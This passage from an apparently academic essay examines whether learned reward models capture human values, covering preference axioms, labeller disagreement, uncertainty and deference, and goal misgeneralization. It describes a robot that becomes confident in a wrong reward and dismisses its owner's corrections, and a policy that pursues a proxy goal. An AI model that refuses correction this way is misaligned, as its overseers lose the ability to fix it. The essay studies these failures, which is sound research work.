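- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which depends only on that step.

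The value of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

which is the Bellman equation with a discount factor that may vary.

The goal of repeating the same action violates the last condition, because the best second action depends on the first. Adding the agent's previous action to the state of the two-state world solves this problem, because a reward of 1 for every repeat then expresses the goal. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough when the reward may depend on the whole history. A reward model for a chatbot already reads the entire response before scoring it, so Abel and colleagues' examples pose little difficulty for single answers.

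The other conditions are harder to get around. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, with at most one near miss a day on average. Careful driving gives 10 trips and 1 near miss, and fast driving gives 14 trips and 2 near misses, so the company prefers careful driving. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the taxi parked on half of all days. Careful driving then averages 5 trips and half a near miss, and fast driving averages 7 trips and one near miss. Both now meet the limit, so the company prefers fast driving. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the company's goal.

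Completeness fails when people cannot compare two things, as Bowling and colleagues suggest may happen with justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can only express goals without such incomparable options. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a reward can express three other kinds of goal, including combining several objectives and avoiding risk.

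An IRL algorithm can still fit a reward to an agent whose preferences don't meet the conditions, but *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns that the result may misrepresent the agent. It also notes that a reward can produce any fixed policy that depends only on the current state, by giving +1 for the policy's action and −1 for every other action. Fitting a reward that reproduces someone's behaviour is therefore no evidence that a reward can express the person's goals.

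### Reasons, disagreement and change

Suppose two people prefer answer A to answer B, one because A is more honest and the other because A is shorter. Their comparisons are identical, but they would disagree about an honest answer that was also long. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or cruelty, which both describe an action and judge it.

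They also argue that people can't always put their values on one scale, as a reward function does. They therefore consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Such tasks include much of what engineers have used reward models for, but not the ambitious version of value learning.

More varied comparisons can answer part of this objection. If the data include honest answers of every length, a reward model can learn which of the two features a person cares about. It still wouldn't learn whether the person would stand by that preference on reflection. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about economists who exclude choices made under addiction, or who "launder" preferences to remove biases. These economists need a view of what counts as a good reason to decide what to exclude, and they can't get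 that view from the preferences alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about reward functions and biases leads to the same conclusion. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which would represent the structure of people's values and their reasons more explicitly.

Disagreement between people causes a separate problem. Suppose 60% of labellers strongly prefer answer X and 40% strongly prefer answer Y. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. It would fit the same difference if everyone slightly preferred X, so the reward doesn't capture the disagreement. If the two answers are equally likely before training, a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 will then give X 98% of the time, even though a large minority strongly prefers Y.

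*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that current methods still treat preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone, even in frameworks that aim to include many points of view. Engineers can fit separate reward models for different groups or users, and benchmarks such as *Personalized RewardBench* now test this. Separate models help when each person can get a different answer, but not when one decision applies to everyone. They also don't settle which of a person's preferences to follow when those preferences change, as when someone asks an assistant to help them quit a habit and later asks for help keeping it.

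Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target: an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate these standards. Reward models could still be useful for this. Engineers could ask labellers which answer better meets the agreed standard, as many rubrics already do, instead of which answer they prefer. This use would fit Leike and colleagues' description of their method as neutral about ethical theories, given enough feedback. But the reward would then measure how well an answer meets the standard, and someone would have to justify that standard without claiming to have inferred it from what people value.

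### A single score without the uncertainty

Russell's argument for deference requires a machine that represents its uncertainty about what people want. The standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, outputs a single number with no estimate of uncertainty. It might give the robot's risky plan from earlier a score of 2, and a policy trained on that score would have no incentive to ask the owner first.

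The best reply to the case for uncertainty comes from the same research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot can learn nothing more about the person, its best policy is to maximise the average of the rewards it still considers possible. If it believes that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it should act as though $\theta$ were 1/6. A language model usually trains against a finished reward model and has nobody to ask, so a single number could be all it needs.

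This reply works only if the number is the average, and a fitted score often isn't. Suppose the reward model's training data includes only one comparison between two unfamiliar kinds of answer. If differences in reward are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference given that one choice is only about 0.4. But the usual loss would still let the model score the chosen answer 5 or 10 points higher, and a policy could then exploit the error.

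Reward modelling can preserve uncertainty about the reward, since disagreement within an ensemble of reward models gives an estimate of it. Leike and colleagues suggest that a deployed agent could use such estimates to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask a person or act cautiously, but in 2018 they thought the methods available for neural networks weren't reliable enough. A policy trained on the ensemble's average score also isn't rewarded for asking questions. It can learn to ask only if asking is one of its available actions and its training includes cases where the answer changes what it should do.

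Keeping the robot uncertain about the reward has a limit, which participants in the discussion of *IRL in General Environments* call the problem of fully updated deference. As the robot learns what its owner wants, it gains less from asking, and eventually it has no reason to accept correction. This is harmless if it has learned the right reward. But if its model of how its owner makes choices is wrong, it may become confident in the wrong reward and treat the owner's objections as mistakes. The robot has a reason to defer only if the owner's answer could tell it something new. One participant noted that some uncertainty will always remain because the data often can't single out one reward, but uncertainty that no human behaviour can resolve gives the robot no reason to defer.

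### Does a trained policy pursue its reward?

Even with a perfect reward model, the policy trained on it can learn a different goal. Suppose that B, the good state in the two-state world, is painted green throughout training. A policy that heads for B and a policy that heads for green places earn the same reward, so training can produce either. If someone paints A green and B grey after training, the second policy goes to A and stays there. The reward function still correctly gives 1 for B, but it no longer affects the policy.

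Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training a network with reward doesn't imply that the network will value reward. In the algorithms he considers, including PPO, reward changes the network's parameters so that some behaviour becomes more likely. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would have to prefer the reward without pizza to pizza without the reward. Turner doesn't expect deep reinforcement learning to produce agents that care mainly about reward in this sense, and he also denies that a reward function describes what a trained agent values.

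According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a later essay by Turner criticises the strategy of writing "what we want" into a training objective and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. He thinks each step adds a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a reward might help teach a policy good behaviour even if it describes human values poorly.

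The strongest reply is that whether the claim holds depends on the algorithm. The online question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with the reward model. It uses the reward model every time it acts, so it would still go to B after the repainting. *Two notions of a goal* adds that once training stops, the states an agent aims for can diverge from the measure that trained it, whereas an agent that is still learning keeps adjusting to that measure.

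The evidence on over-optimisation also shows that training can make a policy's behaviour closely follow a reward, including the reward's mistakes, whether or not the policy represents the reward internally. But the experiments mostly measured policies on the kinds of prompts they had trained on, and Turner's argument matters most in situations that differ from training.

Leike and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they defined the "reward-result gap" as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect IRL would recover from the trained agent's behaviour. The gap can arise because the agent explored too little, training stopped too early or the agent's surroundings changed. It is hard to measure because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. In the green-and-grey example, IRL couldn't distinguish a preference for B from a preference for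 green until someone repainted the rooms. Engineers who want to know what a policy has learned therefore need to test it in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different actions.
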